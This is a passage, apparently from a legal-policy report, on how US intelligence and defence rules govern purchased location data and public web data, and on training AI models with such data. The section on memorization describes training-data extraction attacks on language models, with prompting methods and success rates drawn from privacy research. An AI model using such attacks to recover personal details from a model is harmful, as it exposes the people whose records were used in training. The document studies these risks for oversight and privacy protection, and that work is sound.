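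Agencies take on more of the risk when they want to change the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Defense Department needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade AI systems. Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* adds that rights in a contractor's dataset can let an agency build a comparable model without the original code. But a contractor can license only what it owns. If its dataset consists of scraped newspaper articles, an agency that trains on them makes its own copies, and the newspapers can sue it in the Court of Federal Claims.

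## How defence and intelligence rules treat bought and public data

Most of the limits on what an intelligence agency can do with location data it buys from a broker, or public web pages it copies, come from rules that the executive branch wrote for itself. Presidents and agency heads can change those rules without a vote in Congress. People whose data an agency mishandles also have little recourse. The Privacy Act and FISA give them a right to sue, but Feldman points out that the main intelligence order does not.

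### Executive Order 12333

Section 2.3 of Executive Order 12333, as amended, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep or share information about US persons only under agency guidelines approved by the Attorney General. The section requires those guidelines to allow agencies to collect, keep and share publicly available information.

The panel that advised ODNI in 2022 recalled that, when the order was written, people could ask for an unlisted phone number and usually keep their names out of the newspaper. Few people can stay out of data brokers' files, which the order's permission now covers. The change matters most for the few agencies that may collect only or mainly in the open or from public sources, because they can collect more as brokers put more data on sale.

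ODNI's 2011 guidance adds some conditions, including that an agency must obtain public information lawfully. If a hacker posts instructions for breaking into a bank's systems, that does not make the bank's data public. Under this guidance, an agency gathering training text could copy an open forum but could not exploit a security flaw advertised there.

### What the manual covers

The Defense Department's guidelines are in Manual 5240.01, which took effect on 8 August 2016. NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces the whole text, replacing general references to defence agencies with NSA's name. Procedure 2 covers collecting data, Procedure 3 covers keeping and searching it, and Procedure 4 covers sharing it. Later procedures regulate particular techniques, such as wiretaps and physical searches, which an ordinary purchase does not involve.

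The manual applies to the department's intelligence agencies, the intelligence branches of the armed services and the intelligence staffs of the regional and specialised commands. It also applies to any other defence office while it does foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work.

The manual's protections apply to information that is reasonably likely to identify a specific US person, alone or combined with other information. The rows for 7F3A would probably qualify even without a name. Unless they have specific information to the contrary, officials presume that someone in the United States is a US person and that someone abroad or in an unknown place is not. That presumption fits the way DIA sorted its purchased location data by where each phone was.

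### Ten million phones

Suppose DIA wants to buy a year of location records for 10 million phones from a broker that also sells the file to advertisers. Most of the phones are in the Middle East, and DIA wants to study how foreign armies move supplies. About 400,000 of the phones, including phone 7F3A, have spent time in the United States.

DIA may intentionally collect information about US persons only if it reasonably believes the information is necessary for an authorised intelligence mission and the information fits one of thirteen categories. These include foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, threats to safety and personnel security. The first category is publicly available information, which covers the file because advertisers can buy it too. DIA therefore does not have to show that 7F3A's owner has any connection with a foreign army, only that its mission needs the data.

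Brokered data might not count as public if the broker sells it only to governments. The CIA's guidelines do not treat data as public if the seller has tailored it so much for government use that a similar private buyer could not get it. By that test, a file that advertisers can also buy is public, but Locate X might not be, because Babel Street says it does not sell the product to commercial clients. The ODNI panel left government-only products out of its study and wrote that they would probably need further analysis.

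Classifying data as public has two more effects on collection. Defence agencies must, as far as practicable, collect no more non-public information about US persons than is reasonably necessary, but this limit does not apply to public data. They must also prefer the least intrusive method, and the manual ranks public sources as the least intrusive. The panel concluded that the rules "essentially encouraged" agencies to buy data before trying other methods. It doubted that the ranking still made sense, because buying a large dataset can invade privacy more than a narrower method aimed at one person.

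DIA's duties begin when it receives the file. The manual does not treat data as collected if it only passes momentarily through an agency's computers, which, Feldman explains, lets agencies filter out irrelevant material before their duties begin. DIA sorted its purchased data on arrival and stored the American rows, so it could not have argued that it never collected them. It could have made that argument if its software had discarded the rows as they streamed in. The manual's definition of collection also excludes online information that an employee views without copying, saving or using it, and information that another intelligence agency passes on. If NGA bought the file and shared it with DIA, NGA would have collected it, but DIA would still have to follow the rules on keeping, searching and sharing its copy.

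The main check on a purchase of this size is a review for what the manual calls special circumstances. Officials must consider the volume, proportion and sensitivity of the information about US persons, and how intrusive the collection method is. The review also applies to public data. In the example, Americans' phones make up only 4 per cent of the file, but 400,000 phones is a large number and a year of movements is sensitive. If special circumstances exist, the head of DIA or a delegate must decide whether to authorise the purchase and whether to add safeguards. No set number of Americans triggers the review. The panel thought the provision sound but so general that agencies had wide discretion over when to apply it and what to require.

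Once DIA has the file, it must promptly evaluate whether it may permanently keep the information about US persons. It can hold unevaluated data from a special-circumstances collection for up to five years, and the head of the agency or a delegate can extend that by up to five more. For ordinary collection aimed at people abroad, the manual lets an agency keep incidentally collected information about US persons for up to 25 years.

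DIA may keep information about US persons permanently, rather than for the usual limit of five years, if it reasonably believes its mission needs the information and the information fits one of the collection categories. Purchased data already fits the public category, so the decision depends on need alone. The five-year limit therefore mainly restricts data that nobody has assessed, and a small team probably could not assess 400,000 location histories one by one.

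The rules on searching depend partly on what an analyst is trying to find. Every search must serve the agency's mission or another authorised purpose, and analysts must design it to return as little irrelevant information about US persons as practicable. Agencies must also have written procedures for recording the basis of any search of unevaluated data intended to reveal information about US persons. An analyst who looks up 7F3A, knowing the phone belongs to someone in Virginia, would have to record a reason. An analyst who searches for phones around a barracks in Syria would not, even if the results included an American aid worker's phone. ODNI's 2024 guidance on foundation models addresses training runs, which the manual's search rules do not fit.

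Whether information is publicly available also affects how DIA may share it. DIA may give publicly available information about US persons to any person or organisation. It may also pass information to another intelligence agency so that the recipient can decide whether it is relevant to its own work. DIA should leave out identifying details if the recipient can understand the material without them. Before DIA shares a large amount of unevaluated information about US persons, its head or a delegate must find that a smaller amount would not be enough.

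Data that an agency copies from the web goes through the same stages. The two million forum posts in the Army's slang dataset would count as collected once an Army intelligence unit or its contractor had saved them. Because the posts are public, the unit could collect those written by Americans if it needed them for its mission. If there were many such posts, it would have to consider special circumstances.

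### Defence offices outside the intelligence rules

The manual does not cover recruiters, military police or engineers who build logistics software, unless they are doing intelligence work. It covers the intelligence staff at Special Operations Command's headquarters, but not a special operations unit that uses location data for something other than intelligence.

An older rule, Directive 5200.27, covers these offices. It followed the reaction to the Army's surveillance of civilians during the Vietnam War, when, according to Just Security, one programme had some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The directive bars offices from acquiring information about people and organisations unconnected to the department unless an assigned mission, such as protecting personnel and property, makes it essential. Offices must destroy the information within 90 days unless a law requires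 them to keep it or they have specific authority to do so. The directive protects people in the United States and American citizens abroad, so it would not restrict a file about foreigners overseas.

On paper, an ordinary defence office faces a tighter time limit on Americans' data than DIA does. But the directive dates from long before location brokers existed, and an office can claim that its mission makes a purchase essential. A separate directive, 3115.18, sets department-wide policy on using public information. In May 2026 the U.S. Space Force said department-wide guidance on commercial data was still "forthcoming".

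Data can also move from one set of rules to the other. The ODNI panel warned that an intelligence agency may receive purchased data from an ordinary military unit without signing a contract, so a search of the agency's own procurement files would miss it.

### The 2022 study

The panel had 90 days to examine the agencies' use of commercial data, and it sent its study to the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, in January 2022. ODNI kept the study classified until June 2023, when it released a partly declassified version. According to Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, ODNI was responding to pressure from Senator Wyden and a records request from EPIC. Haines said her office was considering the study's recommendations (ODNI, *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information*, 2023).

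Besides a catalogue of purchases, the panel recommended common standards for acquiring and using commercial data, regular reviews of that data, and more precise guidance on which data is sensitive. It found that almost all the agencies' purchasing procedures covered operational and security risks, but none treated privacy as rigorously. The Treasury Department's board for data questions had no regular member responsible for privacy. The Department of Homeland Security did better, with a review council that included privacy and civil liberties officials and automatically reviewed bulk transfers of personal data.

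The panel raised concerns even about lawful purchases. Officials have used other intelligence databases to spy on romantic partners, and could do the same with commercial data. An agency could use phone records to identify everyone at a protest. The panel also observed that smartphones have led billions of people to carry tracking devices without government involvement, something no government would have been allowed to require.

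ODNI had stated in writing that the intelligence agencies would collect persistent location data under the parts of FISA that require probable cause, in case *Carpenter* applied to foreign intelligence. Meanwhile, DIA was using purchased location data without a warrant. The panel stressed that it was not describing a legal disagreement among the agencies.

### The 2024 framework

ODNI responded with a framework in May 2024. Its *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) explained that commercial data had become more important to the agencies' work while raising new privacy issues. Haines later signed a replacement for the framework, Intelligence Community Policy Memorandum 504 (01). The memorandum sets a minimum standard for all eighteen agencies and adds to their Attorney General guidelines, which prevail wherever they are stricter.

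The replacement applies some principles to all commercial data. Agencies must make reasonable efforts to learn where it originally came from, for instance, and may not use it to disadvantage people because of their religion or race. Most of the duties, however, apply only to data that ODNI classes as sensitive. Data is sensitive if an agency obtains it through a commercial transaction, including a free trial of something that normally costs money, and knows or expects that it contains any of the following:

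- a "substantial volume" of personally identifiable information about US persons;
- more than a minimal amount of data about matters such as the race, religion, health or finances of identifiable US persons;
- more than a minimal amount of data about the sensitive activities of US persons or of anyone in the United States, including activities that establish a pattern of life or make it easier to predict what someone will do.

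The American location histories alone would make DIA's file of 10 million phones sensitive under the policy. The policy would not cover the forum posts, because the Army copied them without any commercial transaction. It also excludes newspapers, books, public records, and small samples that an agency uses only to decide whether to buy the data.

Before buying the phone file, DIA would have to establish that it had a mission need and legal authority. It would have to assess privacy and security risks, check, as far as feasible, whether another agency already had the data, and consider whether a filtered or masked version would be enough. It would then have to judge whether the value of the data probably outweighed the remaining risks. The head of the agency, or a sufficiently senior delegate, would have to approve the purchase and document the analysis. In an emergency, DIA could buy the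 data first and complete these steps promptly afterwards.

DIA would also have to decide whether the file needed extra safeguards. ODNI's examples include limiting who can search the data, auditing searches, masking Americans' details, and requiring a senior official's written approval for searches for information about known US persons. The policy requires "one or more measures, such as" these, so DIA could shorten the access list and provide some training without requiring that approval.

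An exemption for research and development lets an agency skip the sensitive-data requirements if it notifies ODNI beforehand, puts the work under an ethics board or similar body, and uses the data only for that work. Engineers testing whether a model could learn from location histories might qualify. The policy does not specify whether giving the trained model to analysts would count as using the data for something else.

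The Space Force's memorandum shows how strict an agency's rules can be within this framework. Each grade on its sensitivity scale includes the safeguards of the grade below. The highest grade requires lists of named people with access, yearly legal and privacy reviews, and advance approval of searches by a colonel or civilian equivalent. One approval can cover repeated searches for a set period if the search terms stay the same.

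### The argument over discretion

The main objection from critics at the Brennan Center is that the framework does not prohibit any purchases. In Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, they argue that for data that requires a warrant, Congress and the courts have already weighed privacy against the government's needs, and agencies should not redo that weighing themselves. They also object that agencies decide what counts as a "substantial volume", choose their own safeguards, and can leave privacy officials and lawyers out of a purchase for operational security reasons. A later Brennan Center article in Just Security adds that the framework ignores what language models can do. Because a model can sometimes identify a writer from the style and substance of a text, masking names may protect people less than it used to.

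The policy's current definition of personally identifiable information gives a phone's location history as its example, provided that someone could link the history to a person. This qualifies both articles' criticism that the framework doesn't name location data as sensitive. Each agency must still decide how many such histories are "substantial".

ODNI argues that fixed categories are difficult to draw while the types of data, and the ways of combining them, are changing so fast. It also wants agencies to have room to experiment, because their work differs. NSA has used commercial data alongside intercepts to trace hackers' servers, and other agencies use it to study how disasters and disease affect population movements. Safeguards suited to one of these datasets might be useless for the other. The panel agreed that agencies do not need identical rules but found that their practices varied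 more than they should.

The framework allows two agencies holding the same file of Americans' movements to protect it differently. Differences between missions justify different safeguards for different kinds of data, but they do not explain different safeguards for the same data. As a partial check, an agency that treats data as non-sensitive must explain why to ODNI if it knows that another agency has classed similar data as sensitive.

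Senator Tom Cotton defended FBI purchases at a hearing in March 2026, arguing that if anyone else can buy the data, the bureau should be able to use it to catch criminals. The Brennan Center counters that ODNI, by writing the framework, accepted that the government needs rules that private buyers do not.

### Whether the framework is in force

The framework appears to remain in force, though FedScoop reported in March 2026 that its status was unclear. It received a technical amendment on 6 February 2025, after the change of administration, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. That April, Biometric Update's *ODNI launches IC data consortium solicitation to reform commercial data acquisition* reported that ODNI wanted its planned buying consortium to ensure compliance with the framework. The U.S. Air Force's *Headquarters Air Force Guidance Memorandum Establishing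 Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2025) reissued the service's rules for complying with it, and the Space Force made compliance mandatory for its intelligence units in May 2026. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* also lists the framework, under a notice that all such policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

The policy calls for a public report every two years. ODNI must also report to Congress each year, but the policy does not require it to publish those reports. On 9 September 2026 *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* still listed delivery of the required reports as unverified. Sherman, however, criticises law enforcement agencies for not matching the public report that ODNI released that month. Intelligence agencies' annual reports to ODNI must list the intended uses of every sensitive dataset they acquire.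 A plan to train a model on purchased location data should appear there, unless an agency leaves it out to protect intelligence sources and methods.

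## What the rules require when the data trains a model

ODNI's commercial data framework governs whether DIA may buy a file covering 10 million phones, but it sets few limits on what engineers may then build from it. Lawyers for the intelligence agencies addressed that question in interim guidance that ODNI released in November 2024. The guidance applies existing intelligence rules to foundation models and ranks below the Attorney General guidelines it interprets. Its current status is uncertain because in June 2026 President Trump rescinded the policy it accompanied.

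### Acquiring a model

Under the U.S. Intelligence Community's guidance, an agency acquires a model if it runs the model on government or private servers, or accesses it online on terms unavailable to the general public. An analyst who uses a public chatbot on the same terms as everyone else has not acquired the model, though the rules on prompts still apply.

Acquiring a model can count as collecting its training data, depending mainly on whether the agency can access the data in its original form, has the authority to do so, and intends to. Reverse engineering the model counts as a way of accessing the data.

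The intent condition matters because some models reveal their training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test on GPT-J-6B, a language model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. Researchers prompted it 5,000 times with a blank email header, and its replies contained, on average, 374 different addresses from those emails. An agency that acquired GPT-J could do the same. Under the guidance, acquiring the model would probably not count as collecting the emails unless the agency meant to extract them. But the agency should presume that it has collected any new addresses an analyst saves.

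This test could help an agency avoid the rules on bought data. Suppose a broker trains a model on its location file and licenses the model instead of the file. The agency could get predictions about Americans' movements without receiving any of the data, and it would probably not have collected the file. Its review of the training data would have to go only as far as was reasonable and practicable, and it would have to judge that the model's value outweighed any risks it could not reduce. The Justice Department's bulk data rule is stricter when the customer is Chinese, because it can treat access to such a model as a sale of the data.

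ODNI's AI directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), closes only part of this gap. Its limit on training data binds agencies and their contractors, but not companies whose ready-made models an agency acquires.

### Changing a model or connecting it to a database

Stricter rules apply when an agency trains a model on *covered information*, meaning data that its Attorney General guidelines protect, such as information about US persons. The agency must comply with those guidelines, including any applicable rules on how it uses, searches, keeps and shares the data. It needs an authorised purpose and must determine beforehand that the training complies. If the data came from surveillance under FISA, the agency must also coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI.

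The same rules apply to connecting a model to a database for retrieval if the database holds covered information. If DIA fine-tuned a model on its whole phone file, the rules would cover the training because the file includes 400,000 phones that had been in the United States. If DIA removed those phones first, much less of the guidance would apply, though some of the remaining phones might belong to Americans abroad.

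The rules on searching covered information may also apply to prompts given to a model trained on it. The guidance gives the example of a model fine-tuned on data collected under Executive Order 12333, whose users would have to follow that order's search rules. The lawyers also asked agencies to explore ways of marking information about US persons in a model's answers, so that an overseer could trace it to the model and the activity that produced it. They suggested that agencies consider what records to keep of prompts designed to return such information, but required neither step.

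The guidance does not authorise an agency to share a model trained on data it collected, even with another intelligence agency. Any proposal to share one needs a separate legal review.

### Feldman's objection

Feldman, a law student at Yale, accepts the rule on acquiring models but argues that the rule on modifying them cannot work. His test case is the Defense Department's manual on intelligence activities, whose rules assume that information comes in separate records.

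Feldman argues that if one training document reaches the manual's five-year limit for unevaluated information, the agency might have to discard or retrain the whole model. Under the sharing rules, everyone who uses the model might need permission to see the entire training file, even if the model never reveals any of it. An agency also can't share only part of a model, as it could with a file. The search rules are based on searching stored records, but a prompt makes a model generate text.

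Feldman expects cautious lawyers to steer agencies towards commercial models, which bring fewer duties because the agency never sees the training data. Agencies usually can't inspect how the developer trained such a model, and they can't adapt it with protected data without triggering the rules they wanted to avoid. They could instead have a model retrieve data from a database, where they can still log searches and delete rows. But he notes that retrieval makes answers slower, depends on a well-kept database and may not perform as well as a fine-tuned model.

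The guidance can be read more narrowly. It applies the rules "where applicable" to "the covered information", which might mean the training file and not the finished model. Feldman rejects a reading that relies on "where applicable", because the duty to comply is mandatory and a cautious general counsel would read the qualification narrowly. The example about prompts is better evidence for his view, because applying search rules to a model makes sense only if the model still holds the data in some way.

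However, Feldman goes too far in concluding that agencies will be unable to fine-tune models themselves. The strict rules apply only to covered information, so an agency can still train on military doctrine, foreign armies' manuals or synthetic data. ODNI's directive, signed two months after the guidance came out, also requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to issue guidance on models trained on data that may contain bought information or information about US persons, which implies that some training will involve personal data. The difficulty Feldman describes is real for an agency that wants to train on Americans' location histories, but strict rules are also easiest to defend for that kind of data.

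### How much training data comes back out

Feldman also relies on the factual claim that a properly designed model cannot reproduce particular training records on demand. Researchers test this with extraction attacks, in which they give a model the words that came before a secret in its training data and see whether it outputs the secret.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 secrets, all email addresses or phone numbers, among 75,000 other training examples. Each secret appeared between one and fifty times. The researchers fine-tuned four small models, each with one or two billion weights, and prompted them with the text that had preceded each secret. Google's Gemma-2-2B reproduced 46.9 per cent of the secrets that appeared five times and 88.1 per cent of those that appeared ten times. For Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the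 figures were 16.4 and 64.4 per cent. The other two models reproduced few of the secrets that appeared ten times, but 45.8 and 61.7 per cent of those that appeared fifty times.

Different secrets appeared at different frequencies, so the researchers also tested Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 secrets at each frequency. It reproduced none after one appearance, 36 per cent after five and 98 per cent after fifty.

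Repetition matters for bought data because a phone number that reached a broker from several sources may appear in the training data several times. Removing duplicates before training reduces the risk, but engineers may miss entries that differ slightly.

Researchers extracted much less from models trained on hospital records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. The patients' details appeared in the input but not in the answers the models learned to give. When the researchers supplied the text before a name and took the most likely continuation, a Llama model with a billion weights produced one correct name. When they also supplied the name's first letter, it was right 91 times, but with only 15 different names. Before fine-tuning,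 the same model was right 25 times, also with 15 different names.

Repetition also predicted little in the hospital data, explaining less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often names appeared in the output. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and the usefulness of a detail to the model's task matter more. That would help explain the difference between the studies, because Noor and colleagues trained their models to output personal details. If an agency fine-tuned a model to fill in missing fields in brokers' profiles, the training would resemble Noor's experiment more than the hospital study.

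*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the Enron emails reproduced between 1.4 and 6.3 per cent of the email addresses and phone numbers in them, depending on the type of prompt. The rate was never above 0.16 per cent for Enron emails not used in fine-tuning, so chance can't explain the result.

A model can also reproduce text that appears only once in its training data. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested an older model on 1,000 such passages. Given the first half of a passage, their best method recovered the exact second half 50.7 per cent of the time. The passages came from a benchmark built for an extraction contest, so the rate for ordinary text would probably be much lower.

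None of these studies used location histories, the type of purchased data whose military buyers are best documented. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) trained models to predict where a person will go next, each on 2,000 three-day histories from phone users in Shanghai, Shenzhen or a Japanese city. They tested whether each model gave a person's real history from the training data a higher probability than histories with similar habits that were not in that data. If a model had memorised nothing, about 10 per cent of the real histories would rank in the most likely tenth. For a simple neural network, the share was 21.8 per cent in Shanghai, 67 per cent in Shenzhen and 88.9 per cent in the Japanese data.

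In the Shenzhen data, the model most strongly memorised people with regular routines, like the owner of 7F3A. In one attack, the researchers gave a model a person's home location and checked where it placed them during working hours. In the Shanghai data, the attack found the workplace more easily when the model had more strongly memorised the link between that person's home and work. This relationship was weaker elsewhere, and a model trained on millions of phones might memorise a smaller share of them.

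Feldman is right that a model is not a database, since it does not reproduce most of its training records. But a prompt can sometimes retrieve one, and the search rules suit those prompts better than he acknowledges. An agency could require analysts to record a reason when they ask for a named American's phone number, but not when they ask for a summary of army doctrine.

### Deleting one record

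Suppose an agency fine-tunes a language model on 2 million purchased profiles, each containing a person's name, address, phone number and employer. Reviewers then find that one profile, of a woman in Virginia, is irrelevant to the agency's mission, so the agency must delete it.

Correcting the model is harder than deleting the profile from the database. If the engineers went through the file three times in batches of 64, as Noor and colleagues did, the algorithm adjusted the weights 93,750 times. The woman's profile contributed to only three of those adjustments, each time as one of 64 profiles. The engineers cannot simply subtract its share, because the algorithm calculated every later adjustment from weights that her profile had already changed.

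**Full retraining** removes her influence completely. The engineers go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again on the other 1,999,999 profiles. This costs about as much as the first round of fine-tuning, and much less than building the foundation model. Many engineers store all the fine-tuning changes in a small, separate set of weights, which they can delete without touching the original model. Feldman's warning that one deletion could make an agency lose the whole model is therefore more serious for a model trained from scratch.

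Repeated deletions would raise the cost. The agency could save them up and retrain every few months, but it would keep using the old model in the meantime. It could also split the file into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion would require retraining only one of the 20. The combined system might perform worse, because each model would learn from less data.

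Retraining also requires the agency to have kept the other profiles. If the retention rules have already required it to delete the unevaluated ones, it cannot train on them again, so strict limits on keeping data can leave an agency with a model it can no longer correct.

**Approximate unlearning** takes less computation. The engineers train the finished model a little further so that it stops producing the woman's details. Szep and colleagues tested one such method, which lowers the probability that a model gives to chosen words, then trains the model to match the altered probabilities. Methods applied after fine-tuning generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy, a technique that limits each record's influence during training. The results depended heavily on the choice of examples. The engineers need a phone number to make the model forget it,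 so they would have to keep the number until they had finished.

Unlearning does not prove that her data no longer influences the model. If one attack fails to extract her phone number, a different prompt might still succeed. Noor and colleagues also tested whether three common measures of memorization could identify which secrets a model would reveal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measures scored 0.69, 0.69 and 0.54. An inspector could therefore learn little from a reassuring score about whether the model would reveal her number.

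**Discarding the model** is certain to remove her influence if the agency finds every copy, but it also loses what the model learned from everyone else. Discarding makes sense when the agency should never have held any of the data. The Federal Trade Commission's order against X-Mode took a similar approach to products made from improperly obtained location data. For a single profile, it is excessive if the agency can retrain the model without that profile.

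The interim guidance does not specify which of these an agency must do. Under the narrower reading of the rules, deleting the woman's row from the training file would be enough.

### Limiting each record's influence in advance

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results:

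P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here D might contain the woman's profile and D′ might leave it out. S could be the set of all models that would reveal her phone number when prompted. The formula limits how much including her profile can raise the chance that training produces such a model. ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and smaller values give more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

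When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including the woman's profile can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would have been without it, apart from δ. If training without her profile had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a revealing model, including it could raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 10,000.

To achieve this, engineers limit how much any one example can change the weights at each step, then add random noise to hide its remaining influence. When Noor and colleagues trained their four models this way, with ε at 5, none of 9,600 attempts extracted a secret, even one that had appeared fifty times. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise did not reliably prevent extraction. It delayed extraction in some models, but Gemma-3-1B revealed more secrets at fifty repetitions than after ordinary training (83.3 per cent against 61.7).

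The formal guarantee at that setting is much weaker than the test result, because e^5 is about 148. The guarantee covers every possible attack, while the experiment covers only the attacks the researchers tried.

δ also has to suit the size of the file. Noor and colleagues set it at 1 in 100,000. For a file of 2 million profiles, a method that published each profile in full with that probability would satisfy the definition, yet it would expose about 20 people on average. An agency training on a file of that size would need a much smaller δ.

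The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, and one person may have many. If ε is 1 for each record, the limit for someone with ten records is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to offer much protection. A phone such as 7F3A may have thousands of rows. To protect its owner, engineers would have to treat the phone's whole history as a single record, which requires more noise or more data.

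The added noise makes models less accurate. Noor and colleagues measured this on two standard tests, sorting news stories by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ordinary and differentially private training.

| Model | Topics, ordinary | Topics, private | Sentences, ordinary | Sentences, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
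| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 58.0 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7 | 47.8 | 54.1 | 32.4 |

The sentence test has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's last score is no better than guessing. The larger Gemma-2-2B's scores fell the least on both tests, though four small models are too few to show that size explains it. Szep and colleagues found that private training on the hospital summaries cut the model's matches with real patients' names by over 60 per cent, the most of any method, but its results varied widely between runs.

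Differential privacy could also ease the deletion problem. If ε is small, training without the woman's profile would have been nearly as likely to produce the same model, so the agency could argue that it need not retrain. That argument weakens with each further deletion, because the privacy guarantee loosens as more people's data is removed. No current rule recognises the argument.

### The proposed safe harbour

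Feldman wants ODNI and the Justice Department to exempt some models from the rules written for databases. For a model to qualify, an agency would have to show that it does not memorise its training data, test it rigorously with simulated attacks and filter personal details out of its answers. The rules would then apply to what users see. In the longer term, he wants the Attorney General guidelines rewritten to distinguish storing a document from learning from it.

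Intelligence agencies already apply a similar test to classified data. Under ODNI's 2025 directive, each agency's chief AI officer decides whether a model has a reasonable potential to "reveal or recreate" the classified data it was trained on. If it does, its answers normally take the highest classification in that data. Otherwise, officials classify its answers as they would similar work done without AI. This approach suits secrets because the government is entitled to hold them and only wants to keep them from others, whereas privacy rules also limit what the government itself may gather and learn.

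Critics can object that filtering a model's answers leaves both the data purchase and the model's inferences unregulated. They are only partly right about the purchase, because ODNI's framework would still apply when an agency bought sensitive data. But officials could rate the privacy risk as low if only an exempt model would ever process the data, and so approve larger purchases.

The objection about inferences is stronger. A filter can recognise a phone number by its form and block it with little loss to the model. Kouam and colleagues point out that in location data, the patterns that make predictions accurate are themselves the sensitive information. If a model predicts that 7F3A will be at a clinic on Thursday, its answer contains no name or number to filter out, and blocking such answers would defeat the model's purpose. Differential privacy would not solve this either, because a model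 that had learned how people generally move could still make the prediction from a few days of 7F3A's movements.

Feldman can reply that the present rules do not regulate those inferences well either. If they push agencies towards commercial models, analysts will use systems that were trained on huge amounts of personal data under no government standard. A safe harbour would at least reward agencies for measurable protections. This argument is good when a language model is fine-tuned on intelligence reports in which Americans' names appear incidentally, but much weaker when a model is trained on bought location histories, because people's movements are what the agency wants the model to learn.

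### Whether the guidance still applies

Feldman hoped that ODNI would make these changes when the guidance came up for review. The lawyers who wrote the guidance undertook to review it every six months after President Biden issued NSM-25, his memorandum on AI and national security, on 24 October 2024, so four reviews have fallen due. Feldman wrote in 2026 that the agencies had not publicly issued any revision, and none appears to have followed. ODNI also does not appear to have published the guidance on training with bought data that its 2025 directive ordered.

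On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing that guidance. This could include the interim guidance, which took its review timetable from NSM-25 and required agencies to comply with that memorandum's companion framework on AI risks. But the interim guidance mainly explains how to apply Executive Order 12333 and the Attorney General guidelines, which NSPM-11 leaves in place.

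The intelligence community's web page for its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* still listed the interim guidance in July 2026. This is weak evidence that the guidance remained in effect, because the page also listed the companion framework, which is the most obvious candidate for "associated guidance".

Even if the interim guidance has lapsed, an agency that trains on protected data must still follow its Attorney General guidelines. But it would lose the written assurance that acquiring a model is not generally collection, and overseers would lose the clearest official statement that a prompt can count as a search. The new policy on AI in national security systems, which the memorandum called for by 3 September 2026, may have to fill the gap. Separately, according to PolicyRisk's summary, a 2023 statute requires the director of national intelligence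 to maintain policies on how the agencies buy, build and use AI, and to review them at least once a year.

The new memorandum allows agencies to develop AI internally where a commercial product would be unsuitable, which further weakens Feldman's prediction that they will be unable to do so. It also orders them to begin exchanging data and models by 3 October 2026. The interim guidance had left the sharing of models trained on collected data to separate legal review, and the memorandum does not settle whether agencies may share a model fine-tuned on purchased records about Americans. If they did, an agency that had to delete the Virginia woman's profile might need to find every copy of the model that other agencies were running.

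## How personal data shapes the systems trained on it

The rules limit which records an agency may train on, but those records largely determine what the model gets right and which people it misclassifies. A model trained to recognize couriers from seven phones will flag phones that resemble those seven, and one trained on app users' ordinary movements may flag other people's routines as unusual.

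The public evidence about actual systems varies in strength. The NSA described SKYNET, a program that learned from phone records, in slides that later leaked. Researchers with defence or intelligence funding have published papers on face datasets and simulated city populations. The evidence that Israeli military intelligence built a language model from Palestinian conversations comes from journalists. Nobody has publicly identified a military model trained on purchased location records. It is reasonable to suspect that one exists, because agencies have bought such records in bulk and Britain's official reviewer said that the country's intelligence services sometimes train models on commercial data.

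| System | Personal data | Source of the data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | Phone records from Pakistan | Signals intelligence | NSA's own slides |
| Research face datasets | Photographs and video | Cameras on campus, or copying from the web | Research papers |
| HAYSTAC simulations | Answers to a US travel survey; other inputs unclear | Public survey | Research papers and programme documents |
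| Unit 8200's language model | Palestinian calls and texts | Interception | Press investigation |
| Commercial language models that militaries use | Web pages that mention people | Mostly scraping | Court cases and research |
| A US military model of bought location histories | Brokered phone locations | Purchase | Inference only |

### SKYNET and the problem of rare targets

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces twenty slides, the first dated 5 June 2012, about the NSA's search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The agency started with about 55 million selectors (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The figure counts phones or SIM cards, and one person may have several. For each selector, NSA software calculated 80 measures of the phone's movements and use. For example, couriers' phones connected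 to more cell towers than typical phones did.

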